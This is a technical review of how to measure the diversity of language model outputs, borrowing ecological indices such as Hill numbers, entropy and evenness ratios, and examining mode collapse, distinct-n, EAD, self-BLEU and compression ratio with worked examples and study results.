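# Measuring the diversity of language model outputs with ecological diversity indices

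## What output diversity means and why its measurement is disputed

Output diversity is how much a language model's replies to the same prompt vary. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a reply, software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a stop token. This is called sampling. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can lead to many replies, and the model in effect defines a probability distribution over all of them.

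Since at least 2023, researchers have reported that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant narrows the distribution of its outputs. They call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. How severe it is depends on how diversity is measured, and there is little agreement on which measure to use. Ecologists faced the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to reduce a list of species and their numbers to a single figure, and much of their work applies to language models.

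### One prompt, two models

A request for a random number is about the simplest case. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for an integer between 1 and 30 and computed the exact probability of each answer by adding up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell it. The paper compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned versions that developers release as assistants. The base version of Google's gemma-3-4b spreads its answers almost evenly. In a thousand valid replies, its most likely answer, 5, would appear about 60 times, compared with 33 for a perfectly even spread. The number 17 would appear about 31 times in the base version's thousand replies, but the tuned version would give it practically every time.

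Other models narrow less. Ansari measures narrowing by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and equal probabilities. This is the fraction of probability that would have to move to other integers to make the distribution even. The distance rises from 0.14 to 0.97 for gemma-3-4b, the maximum possible with 30 integers, and from 0.06 to 0.52 for OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. It rises in all 15 pairs of models.

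"Less diverse" can mean several things here. A model may give fewer distinct answers, as the tuned models do when they almost never return 1 or the top number of the range. It may also be able to give every answer but nearly always give the same one, as gemma-3-4b does with 17, so that the other 29 integers would appear only after a great many draws. Longer replies may all be worded differently yet be much alike. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked for short biographies of invented historical figures and found that most of the figures were named Elara. When they asked for a Greek god or goddess, the model returned Zeus at every setting they tried, and only the phrasing around the name varied.

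### Sampling settings, training stages and embeddings

Temperature is one of two sampling settings that affect all such results. The model gives each candidate token a score, the logit z, and the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature. Sampling at T = 1 uses the model's own distribution. A lower temperature favours the leading tokens more, and a higher one makes the distribution more even. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits, so temperature has limited effect on a very sharp distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to return answers in stated proportions and found gaps of up to about 16 between the top two tokens. Turning a gap of 14 into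 a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

The other setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.95. In one of Ansari's cases, which used a small Qwen model at temperature 0.7, this step reduced the possible answers from 30 to 5. On a second machine with different numerical rounding, 11 remained. A count of distinct answers can therefore depend partly on the settings and the hardware.

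Base models come out of pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens, much of it web text. Post-training follows and usually combines several methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model goes on predicting tokens, now on example prompts paired with good replies.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its sampled replies score higher.
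- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the same kind of pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a check that a program can run, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests.

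The main versions of the open model family Olmo 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in turn. Its developers released a copy after every stage, which allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, to look for the point at which diversity falls. They drew 16 replies per prompt and compared them through embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a separate network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. One minus this value is the cosine distance, and the diversity score was its average over the 120 pairs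 that 16 replies form. On story prompts, this score fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the post-trained reasoning version, while a measure of variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which on its own would have suggested a gain in diversity.

### Outputs as individuals, answers as species

In the ecological analogy, a single output is an individual, an output type (a class of outputs that count as the same answer) is a species, and the model's distribution of outputs for one prompt is the community. A type's share, the fraction of outputs that belong to it, corresponds to a species' relative abundance. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies the analogy almost literally. It groups the claims that models produce about a topic by meaning and treats each group as a species. It then computes an effective number, which is the number of equally common, wholly distinct types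 that would give the same diversity. By this measure, a model with twice the effective number of another is twice as diverse.

The analogy between ecology and text is weakest in the definition of a species. Biologists also disagree about species boundaries, but they can use ancestry and interbreeding as evidence, and texts offer nothing comparable. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and concluded that text has "no agreed-upon units of variation". One of the 13 had noticed that her stories about a boy and his pet had many different plots, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido, and she wondered whether that made the stories similar. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) used a second model to label each story on eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name,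 and then averaged the diversity across the eight. The Joe and Fido stories would score well on some of these attributes and very badly on the main character's name. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it hides this difference.

Language models are easier to sample than animal populations. An ecologist catches a limited number of animals, and catching them may alter the population. Anyone with access to a model can run a prompt ten thousand times under the same conditions, and no draw affects the next. For short answers from a closed list, one can compute the shares without sampling, as Ansari did. Stories have far too many possible texts for this, so rare types that never appear in the sample remain a problem for models too. A model's community is also, in a sense, less fixed than a forest's, because changing the prompt's wording or the temperature produces a different one.

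### How ecologists came to doubt their indices

Researchers who agree on what counts as a species can still disagree about how to measure diversity. In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert complained that his colleagues had defined diversity in so many ways that the term now conveyed only "something to do with community structure". Some used it to mean richness, the number of species. Others meant a combination of richness and evenness, which is how equally the individuals are spread over the species. Several popular indices that combine the two came from information theory, and Hurlbert remarked that no one had yet specified what a number of bits per individual meant for the organisms.

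His most damaging objection is that an index combining richness and evenness has to weight one against the other, and no weighting is objectively correct because diversity has no agreed definition. Different indices can therefore rank the same communities in opposite orders without either ranking being mistaken. In an invented example, model A gives four answers, each 25% of the time, while model B gives one answer 60% of the time and twenty others 2% of the time each. B is more diverse by number of distinct answers (21 to 4) and by Shannon entropy, the usual information-theoretic index (minus the sum of p ln p over the shares p), which is 1.87 for B and 1.39 for A. But A is more diverse by the probability that two replies differ, which is 0.75 for A and 0.63 for B.

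Hurlbert advised ecologists to give up the word "diversity" and report quantities with a direct meaning. One quantity he proposed is the probability just used, that two individuals met at random belong to different species, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. This probability matters to an insect searching for its host plant, and for language models it can be read as the chance that two people who ask the same question get different answers. Its scale is awkward, though, because communities of 2, 10 and 100 equally common species score 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. Hurlbert therefore also converted the probability into the number of equally common species that would produce it, which is an effective number, although he didn't use that term.

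Ecologists kept using the word "diversity" and kept adding indices. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history for computer scientists and quotes an ecologist who still saw a "jungle" in 2005. Meanwhile, agreement has grown on Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers with one parameter that sets how much weight common species get. The ecologist Tuomisto presents Hill's 1973 paper as an attempt at a logically coherent definition amid the confusion that Hurlbert described. Chao, Chiu and Jost (2014), in *Unifying Species Diversity, Phylogenetic Diversity, Functional Diversity*, reported that the use of Hill numbers was increasing, and it is still spreading. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), for example, finds that four measures of how many genetic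 variants contribute to a trait all belong to the family. Hurlbert's difficulty over weights remains, but Hill numbers make the weight an explicit parameter that the researcher has to choose.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Richness and evenness leave out how different the species are from one another. A widely used scheme from the policy researcher Andy Stirling adds this as a third component. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) defines variety as the number of types, balance as how evenly the individuals are distributed over them, and disparity as how far the types differ in their features. Ecologists call the first two richness and evenness, and discuss the third in terms of similarity. In Stirling's example, an electricity supply from coal, nuclear and wind power is more disparate than one that draws the same proportions from three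 sorts of coal. Among the model outputs above, the missing endpoints are a loss of variety, gemma-3-4b's fixation on 17 is a loss of balance, and the many Elaras are a loss of disparity.

Estève and colleagues used the three components to sort the measures of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. They collected 308 papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, all from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Of the 269 relevant ones, 188 put a number on diversity. These used about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and a few names, self-BLEU for one, stood for more than one measure. Authors rarely justified their choice. The largest families, along with the smallest one of interest, were these:

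| Family | What it computes | Component | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | Number of types | Variety | 78 |
| Average pairwise distance | Mean distance between items | Disparity | 52 |
| Type-token ratio | Distinct words or phrases divided by the total | No clear fit | 43 |
| Entropy and relatives | Spread of the shares | Variety and balance | 21 |
| Pure balance | Evenness alone | Balance | 3 |

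NLP researchers hardly ever measure evenness on its own, yet it is the component that changed most in gemma-3-4b. The survey also found no measure that combined disparity with variety or balance, although ecologists have several. About half of the measures did not fit Stirling's scheme, and Estève and colleagues doubt whether some of those, including the type-token ratio, measure diversity at all. Their search did not cover the machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on post-training appears, and practice has changed somewhat since 2024. For example, Karouzos and colleagues report four measures together, including an effective number that accounts for similarity.

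### The choices behind a diversity score

Estève and colleagues want authors to answer a list of questions, beginning with why more diversity would be good in their case. The answer affects every later decision. They have to decide what counts as one type, such as an exact string, a meaning or a character's name, and how much weight to give common types against rare ones, which is what separated models A and B. They also have to decide how to treat similarity. A plain count treats two near-identical plots as being as different as a comedy and a war story, while a distance-based measure depends on the network or rule that supplies the distances.

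Measured diversity depends on how outputs are requested as well as how many are sampled, so results from separate calls and results from a single conversation are not interchangeable. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to return one of two letters, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and got A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave the right proportions. Springer and colleagues obtained more varied stories by requesting several within one conversation, though the stories were still less varied than the base model's.

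Pooling outputs from different models can change the measured diversity even when the outputs themselves stay the same. The tuned gemma-3-4b gives 17 with near certainty, and the smaller gemma-3-1b gives 15. Each model on its own has an effective number of about one, but when their outputs are pooled in equal amounts, the effective number is two.

Part of the variety in a base model's outputs consists of mistakes, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) counts diversity as meaningful only where it widens the range of valid, useful replies. Even a count of distinct correct answers can mislead. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that a model that is right more often may find more distinct solutions in a fixed number of tries while its solutions become less diverse. The paper instead measures how often two correct replies use different solutions.

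Mode collapse is concentration relative to some reference, which may be the base model, human writers or an even spread. Few would dispute using an even spread when a model is asked for a random integer. For open-ended writing, the choice of reference can determine whether a model counts as collapsed, as a dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind" shows. A group of researchers had used that name in arguing that language models give strikingly homogeneous replies to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that those replies were compared with replies to unrelated prompts, and that much of the measured similarity comes simply from answering the same prompt. They also re-examined the best-known example, metaphors about time that supposedly fall into two clusters, and found that neither clustering the replies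 nor labelling what each one compares time to supported the two-cluster claim. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

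## Richness, evenness and effective numbers

Once researchers have agreed which outputs count as the same answer, each prompt has S output types with shares p that add up to 1. The measures below turn these shares into a single number. They treat any two types as wholly different and take the shares as known. The report covers similarity between types and small-sample errors later.

### From entropy to Hill numbers

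Two raw indices are in common use. Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how surprising an output is on average and equals ln S when S types are equally common. Its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. The Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ p², is Hurlbert's probability that two outputs differ. The sum Σ p² is the collision probability, the chance that they match.

In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill put both indices, suitably rescaled, into one family along with richness. The Hill number of order q is

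D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The rarity of a type with share p is 1/p, so a type with a 1% share has rarity 100. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) shows that D_q is an average of these rarities, weighted by share, and that q determines the kind of average. Order 0 is the arithmetic mean, Σ p × (1/p), which equals S because each type contributes 1. Order 2 is the harmonic mean, 1/Σ p². As q increases, the average moves towards the smallest rarities, which are those of the common types.

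At q = 1 the exponent 1/(1−q) is undefined, but D_q has a limit there. The numerator and denominator of ln D_q = ln(Σ p^q)/(1−q) both go to zero as q approaches 1, and the ratio of their derivatives approaches H = −Σ p ln p. So D₁ = exp(H), known in language modeling as perplexity. As q goes to infinity, the largest share dominates the sum, and D_∞ = 1/p_max.

Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, also describe two of these numbers in terms of repeated draws. D₂ is the average number of pairs of outputs one must draw to get a pair of the same type, and D_∞ is the average number of single outputs one must draw to get the most common type.

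### The replication principle

If a model gives 100 answers equally often and a tuned version gives only 10 of them equally often, tuning has removed 90% of the answers. The Gini-Simpson index falls by 9%, from 0.99 to 0.90, and entropy falls by half, from 4.61 to 2.30. Every Hill number falls by 90%, from 100 to 10.

The percentages also depend on how many answers the model had before training. If training reduced 10,000 answers to 1,000, the proportional loss would be the same, but entropy would fall by a quarter and the Gini-Simpson index by less than a tenth of one percent. A researcher who reported that index would conclude that diversity had barely changed.

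The replication principle states that if n collections have the same shares but no types in common, pooling them in equal amounts must give n times the diversity of one of them. Van Dam traces the principle to Hill's 1973 paper. Hill numbers satisfy it at every order. Pooling replaces each share p with n shares of p/n, which multiplies Σ p^q by n^(1−q), and the outer exponent 1/(1−q) turns that factor into n. Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index do not satisfy the principle, because pooling adds ln n to entropy, whatever its initial value, and only moves the Gini-Simpson index closer to 1.

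The ecologist Lou Jost argued against using raw indices as measures of diversity in 2006. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies Hill numbers to generated pictures, recounts his argument that entropy is not itself diversity but can be converted into it by taking the exponential. Others have adopted Jost's distinction between entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and Hill numbers, which measure diversity in types.

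A raw index ranks two models in the same order as its Hill number, because entropy rises whenever exp(H) does and the Gini-Simpson index rises whenever D₂ does. The complaint therefore applies only when someone uses a raw index to say how much diversity a model has lost, but claims about mode collapse are usually about the amount lost.

### What singles out the Hill numbers

Many formulas satisfy the replication principle, so it can't justify the Hill numbers alone. Leinster proved that they are the only measures that satisfy it together with five other conditions. In words, the six conditions are:

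- The order in which one lists the types makes no difference.
- Adding a type with a share of zero makes no difference.
- Small changes in the shares of the types present cause only small changes in diversity.
- A collection with a single type has diversity 1.
- The replication principle holds.
- If one splits the outputs into groups that share no types, and keeps the groups' sizes fixed, then the diversity of the whole cannot fall unless the diversity of some group falls.

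The first four are hard to object to. The last is more demanding and excludes some measures that look reasonable, such as a score that averages richness and D₂. Suppose a model's outputs fall into two groups, one with 90% of the outputs and the other with a single answer that makes up the remaining 10%. If the larger group has three equally common types, its score is 3. If it instead has four types, one with a share of 68.3% and three with 10.6% each, its richness is 4 and its D₂ is 2, so its score is also 3. But the score for the whole model is 3.79 in the first case and 3.70 in the second, even though neither group's score has changed. Anyone who finds this acceptable has no reason to accept the theorem's conclusion.

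The theorem also admits negative orders, which give very large weight to the rarest types and can rate an uneven distribution above an even one with the same types. Leinster excludes them by also requiring that no distribution over n types score higher than the even one.

Researchers in other fields have also arrived at the Hill numbers. In genetics, *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* examines a broad class of averages that others had proposed for counting the variants behind a trait, and finds that only the Hill numbers in that class behave as effective numbers. In importance sampling, statisticians draw from a convenient distribution and reweight the draws to represent another. Martino and Elvira set five conditions for a measure of how many ordinary draws a weighted set is equivalent to. One is in effect the replication principle, which requires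 that repeating a set of weights M times multiply the count by M. The Hill formula meets all five conditions, while formulas built on a rival family, the Tsallis entropies, generally do not.

None of these arguments picks a value of q, so Hurlbert's difficulty over weights remains.

### Profiles that cross

A lot can depend on q, as two new invented models show. From here on, model A gives one answer 91% of the time and nine others 1% of the time each, and model B gives three answers equally often.

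| Order q | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | exp(H) | 1.65 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/Σ p² | 1.21 | 3 |
| ∞ | 1/p_max | 1.10 | 3 |

A is more than three times as diverse as B by a count of types, but B is about two and a half times as diverse as A at order 2. The diversity profile, the curve of D_q against q, starts at 10 for A and drops steeply, while B's profile is a flat line at 3. The two profiles cross near q = 0.57, so A is more diverse only under measures fairly close to a plain count of types.

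Which model counts as more diverse depends on the purpose. Two people who ask A the same question will get the same answer 83% of the time, against 33% for B, so a developer worried about users all hearing the same thing should prefer B. A scientist who runs the model thousands of times to collect every hypothesis it can produce should prefer A.

Leinster explains that a profile never rises as q increases, and is flat only when all the types present are equally common. The profile also determines the types' shares, though not which share belongs to which type. In his most lopsided example, the great apes, humans make up 99.99% of the individuals across eight species, so the profile falls sharply from 8 at q = 0 to barely above 1.

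Profiles often cross in real data. Leinster used published Hill numbers for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. If an ecologist reported only one order for those pairs, the ranking would depend on which order they chose. When two profiles do not cross, the community with the higher profile is more diverse at every order, and q affects only the size of the gap. Profiles from field data typically cross at most once, though in theory they can cross any number of times.

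### Can evenness be separated from richness?

A Hill number of order 1 or more combines richness with evenness, but it is useful to measure the two separately, as Van Dam's figures on American employment show. Between 1850 and 1960, the effective number of industries at order 1 rose from 10 to around 80. The number of industries with at least one worker stayed between about 120 and 140, so nearly all of the increase came from workers being spread more evenly across industries.

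The simplest way to express this is to write D₁ = S × (D₁/S) and call the second factor evenness. Evenness rises from roughly 0.08 to 0.6 for the industries and is 0.165 for model A. This factorization always exists, but people dispute whether evenness is independent of S. It is not entirely independent, because D₁ is never less than 1, so D₁/S is never less than 1/S. A model with only two types therefore has an evenness of at least 0.5, even if it produces one of them almost every time.

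Several other ratios exist, but each has its own defect. The table compares four of them on model A, on an equal mix of two copies of A that share no answers, and on a model that gives one answer 99.9% of the time and another 0.1%. Model B scores 1 on all four.

| Ratio | Model A | Two copies of A | 99.9% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H / ln S | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| D₁ / S | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
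| (D₁ − 1)/(S − 1) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| D₂ / D₁ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

Normalized entropy, H/ln S, is probably the most familiar ratio. It always runs from 0 to 1, but it nearly doubles when two copies of A are pooled, even though one type in ten is still 91 times as common as each of the others. D₁/S is stable under pooling, but it gives near-total dominance by one answer an evenness score three times that of A. The third ratio corrects this but is not stable under pooling. The last ratio avoids richness, but its numerator and denominator both approach 1 as a single answer takes over, so it would give a nearly perfect evenness score to the tuned gemma-3-4b, which answers 17 practically every time.

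No other ratio can fix all of this. Suppose a measure stays the same when copies are pooled and is near 0 whenever one type has nearly all the outputs. The two-type model in the last column then scores near 0, so two pooled copies of it must also score near 0, although two answers now have nearly half the outputs each. A model with four types, one of which has nearly all the outputs, scores near 0 too. The measure therefore gives nearly the same score to both cases, although the pooled copies are plainly more even.

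Ratios that include S are also sensitive to very rare answers. If model A had one more distinct answer with a share of 0.01%, no user would notice, yet D₁/S would fall from 0.165 to 0.150. It is safer to report richness and a Hill number of higher order side by side, without the ratio. This does not isolate evenness, but both numbers are easy to interpret.

How human text compares with model text has depended on the measure used. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) asked whether models could stand in for people in market research. They had answers from 173 American students, who gave words they associated with five cities and completed sentences about a great or terrible visit to each. They gave six models the same tasks at various temperatures and with different prompts, and collected a similar number of replies for each combination.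 They then measured the distribution of words in each set of replies.

For the main comparison, France and Albinsson ran each model at two settings, one meant to give low diversity and the other high. The students ranked first on normalized entropy in both sentence tasks and second in word association, but they were average on the Gini-Simpson index in all three. France and Albinsson suggest that people use a broad and fairly even vocabulary but share a few stock associations with each city, which raise the collision probability. That is plausible, but the students also wrote some of the shortest replies. A larger share of the words in shorter text occur only once, which tends to raise normalized entropy, so brevity may explain part of their lead.

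The indices also ranked the models differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 had fewer distinct words per word written and fewer words that occurred only once than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they had higher entropy and a lower collision probability. The Gemini setting that came closest to the students' scores got much of its word diversity from invented compounds such as "walletemptying" and "gumboscented". All of these scores measure the diversity of words, so a model could match the students' scores without expressing as many different ideas about Nashville.

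### Richness and concentration in a model trained on its own text

Richness and higher-order diversity can also move in opposite directions as a model trains. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, for nine generations, training each new version on text written by the previous one. He varied the training temperature, the temperature at which the model wrote its training text, between runs. To measure diversity, he counted words rather than answers as types. He used the same sampler for every version, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95, so that any difference came from the model.

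Srivastava reports Rényi entropies, which are the base-2 logarithms of the Hill numbers. A gain of one bit means the effective number has doubled. The order-2 entropy is called collision entropy, and the order-infinity entropy is called min-entropy. The table gives the changes in bits from the original model to the ninth generation, averaged over five runs. The last column gives perplexity on a Jane Austen novel that was not in the training text, as a multiple of its starting value. Higher perplexity means the model assigns lower probability to human writing.

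| Training temperature | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −4.35 | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | 11.6× |
| 0.90 | −2.91 | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8× |
| 1.00 | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8× |
| 1.10 | +0.88 | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1× |
| 1.25 | +1.44 | +4.36 | +6.62 | +6.66 | 45.0× |

Diversity of every order falls at a low training temperature and rises at a high one. As the temperature increases between these extremes, the orders switch from loss to gain one at a time, starting with the highest. Using extra runs near temperature 1, Srivastava estimates that min-entropy switches at 0.927, collision entropy at 0.962, Shannon entropy at 0.997 and richness at 1.035. The sequence was the same in all 4,000 resamples of the five runs. The third decimals mean little, because he interpolated between the temperatures he tested, and adding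 more temperatures moved the estimate for collision entropy from 0.949 to 0.962.

Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 lies between the outer crossings. In the first 13,000 words of output, the ninth generation has 24% fewer word types than the original model, but its collision entropy is 0.91 bits higher, so its Hill number of order 2 is nearly twice as large. A researcher could truthfully report either a loss or a gain in diversity, depending on the index. The change in richness also depends on the amount of text. Over the full texts, which run to tens of thousands of words, the ninth generation has 43% fewer types than the original, but within the first 1,000 words it has more.

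The gain at order 2 comes from changes in how often function words appear. The word "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%, and the original model's ten most common words, all function words like "of" and "to", account for slightly more than the whole drop in collision probability. With the 50 most common words excluded, diversity is lower than in the original model at every order. Higher-order measures of word counts largely measure function words, so a text that scores as more diverse because it uses "the" too rarely may just be ungrammatical.

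Srivastava repeated the main experiment with five new random seeds, after fixing the analysis in advance. The crossings were at 0.906, 0.962, 0.999 and 1.032, in the same order in all 4,000 resamples. Min-entropy also crossed before richness in four other settings: GPT-2 with LoRA (which trains only a small set of added weights), OLMo-2-1B, a German GPT-2 and a Hindi one. The Hindi result is weak because none of the temperatures he tested showed fewer types together with higher min-entropy. He also recounted the English and Hindi texts in other units, such as characters and bytes, which gave 13 distinct sets of measurements. Min-entropy crossed before richness in 12 of them, and the full order held in 9.

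At temperature 1, the output was less concentrated than before when measured by single words, but more concentrated when measured by three-word phrases. The most common phrases took up a larger share of the text, partly because the model had begun to repeat itself in loops such as "haydn haydn haydn".

The sequence has no full explanation. In an idealized model with unlimited data, all the positive orders would switch at exactly temperature 1 and richness would never change. A simulation with finite samples and a little smoothing reproduced the late crossing of richness, but it could not separate min-entropy from collision entropy.

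The result is a reason to be careful with measures of mode collapse, but it provides little evidence about the effects of alignment training. The largest model Srivastava trained has about 1.5 billion parameters, the texts are literary, and no run used human preferences or a reward. Self-training may well change word frequencies in ways that preference optimization does not.

He also asked whether the direction of change could serve as an alarm for falling quality, measured by perplexity on human text. No order was reliable. When he trained GPT-2 on human books instead of its own output, richness fell and min-entropy rose, just as in self-training at temperature 1, but perplexity improved to 0.6 times its starting value. In a follow-up with matched amounts of training, an alarm set to fire on large changes or opposite signs fired for all five self-trained models, but also for all five trained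 on human text.

Even a recovery in diversity can be misleading. With top-p at 0.6 during training, raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity rose from 11.6 to 37.3 times its starting value. Srivastava recommends reporting diversity at several orders for a stated text length and measuring quality separately.

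## Counting distinct words and phrases

Srivastava counted words rather than answers, and many of the diversity scores that researchers report for language models do the same. These scores can be computed without deciding which replies give the same answer, but they measure variety in wording rather than in answers.

The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "The cat sat" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("the cat" and "cat sat") and one 3-gram.

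### Distinct-n and the length of the text

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of replies (N) divided by the total number of n-grams (C). For single words, it is the type-token ratio. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) traces this ratio to research on children's language in the 1940s and 1950s. In ecological terms, distinct-n is richness (N) divided by sampling effort, measured as the number of individuals caught (C).

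This division is not a fair correction because richness doesn't grow in proportion to effort. Almost every word is new early in a sample, but later most are repeats. The table shows the expected scores for words drawn independently from a vocabulary of 30,522, both when all words are equally common and when their frequencies follow Zipf's law. Zipf's law is a rough description of real language in which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. The last column gives a corrected score, EAD, explained below.

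| Words drawn | Distinct-1, equal frequencies | Distinct-1, Zipf's law | EAD, Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

Distinct-1 falls by more than two thirds in both cases, even though the source of the words is the same in every row. A terse model would therefore score as more diverse than a wordy one, even if both drew on the same vocabulary in the same proportions.

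Distinct-n also does not separate repetition within a reply from repetition between replies. A set of ten identical replies, each containing ten different words, has a distinct-1 of 0.1. So does a set of ten replies that each repeat a single word ten times, with a different word in each reply.

### The expectation-adjusted version

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the denominator with the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length. They called the result Expectation-Adjusted Distinct, or EAD. If the vocabulary has V equally common words, the chance that a given word never appears in C draws is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is V times the chance that a word does appear, so

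EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

EAD is the observed richness divided by the expected richness of a same-sized sample from a perfectly even community. If all words were equally common, EAD would be about 1 at every text length. Words in real text are not equally common, but Liu and colleagues assumed that the expected count for real text is roughly proportional to the count for the even case.

The assumption holds only loosely in the Zipf column, where EAD falls from 0.58 to 0.42 and then rises to 0.55, though it is still much steadier than distinct-1. It rises again because an even source has almost used up its vocabulary by 100,000 words, while a Zipf source is still producing rare words for the first time. With enough text, EAD approaches N/V, the fraction of the vocabulary that has appeared. On real text, Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed level with length for film subtitles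 and Reddit posts but declined for Twitter posts. They suggest that Twitter's length limit makes people pack more into fewer words.

They also advise that the exact value of V matters little once it exceeds about 30,000. That is true for 1,000 words, but at 100,000 words, raising V from 30,522 to 128,000 more than doubles the denominator.

EAD's correction has almost no effect for phrases. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) sets V to the vocabulary size raised to the power n, which is about 930 million for 2-grams and a vocabulary of 30,522 words. The expected number of repeats in a set of replies with 5,000 2-grams is then about 0.01, so EAD is practically equal to distinct-2 and has the same length problem.

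Liu and colleagues tested EAD against crowdworkers' ratings of diversity for ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, EAD had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.62. The test covered only ten systems, and its instructions told raters not to count distinct words, on the grounds that new words are harder to add in longer sentences, so the raters were already partly applying the correction that the test was meant to validate.

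### Self-BLEU and compression ratio

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score, to compare replies with one another. For several values of n, BLEU calculates the fraction of a translation's n-grams that also occur in a human reference. It takes the geometric mean of these fractions and lowers the score of translations that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each reply using the other replies as references, then averages the scores. A high average means low diversity.

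Self-BLEU also treats each exact n-gram as a type, but its ecological counterpart depends on the version. Some researchers compare replies in pairs, which gives an average similarity between two individuals. Others compare each reply with all the rest at once, which gives a score closer to coverage, the share of the output that belongs to types already seen. This second score tends to rise as more replies are sampled, because there is more text for each n-gram to match.

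Compression ratio measures repetition without a fixed unit such as the word. It is the size of a file containing all the replies divided by the file's size after compression with a program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string of characters with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The nearest ecological quantity is Shannon entropy, since the compressed size per character is a rough upper estimate of how unpredictable the text is. Gzip searches only about the previous 32,000 characters for a match, so in a large file it can miss the repetition between two identical replies that are far apart.

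Papers differ on whether a higher ratio means more or less repetition, so a reader has to check the direction before comparing two papers. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above, in which a higher value means more repetition, but its description in words inverts the formula. *SPA* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to models, treats lower values as more redundant.

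### Five wordings against five answers

Suppose someone asks two models where to spend the summer, five times each. The first model always recommends Rome:

- You should visit Rome this summer.
- Rome would be my first choice.
- Consider a trip to Italy's capital.
- I suggest spending it in Rome.
- Why not try the Eternal City?

The second always produces "You should visit ... this summer", with Rome, Lisbon, Kyoto, Oslo and Cairo in the gap. Every reply has six words, so length does not affect the comparison.

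| Measure | Five wordings of Rome | Five cities in one template |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Self-BLEU, n up to 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
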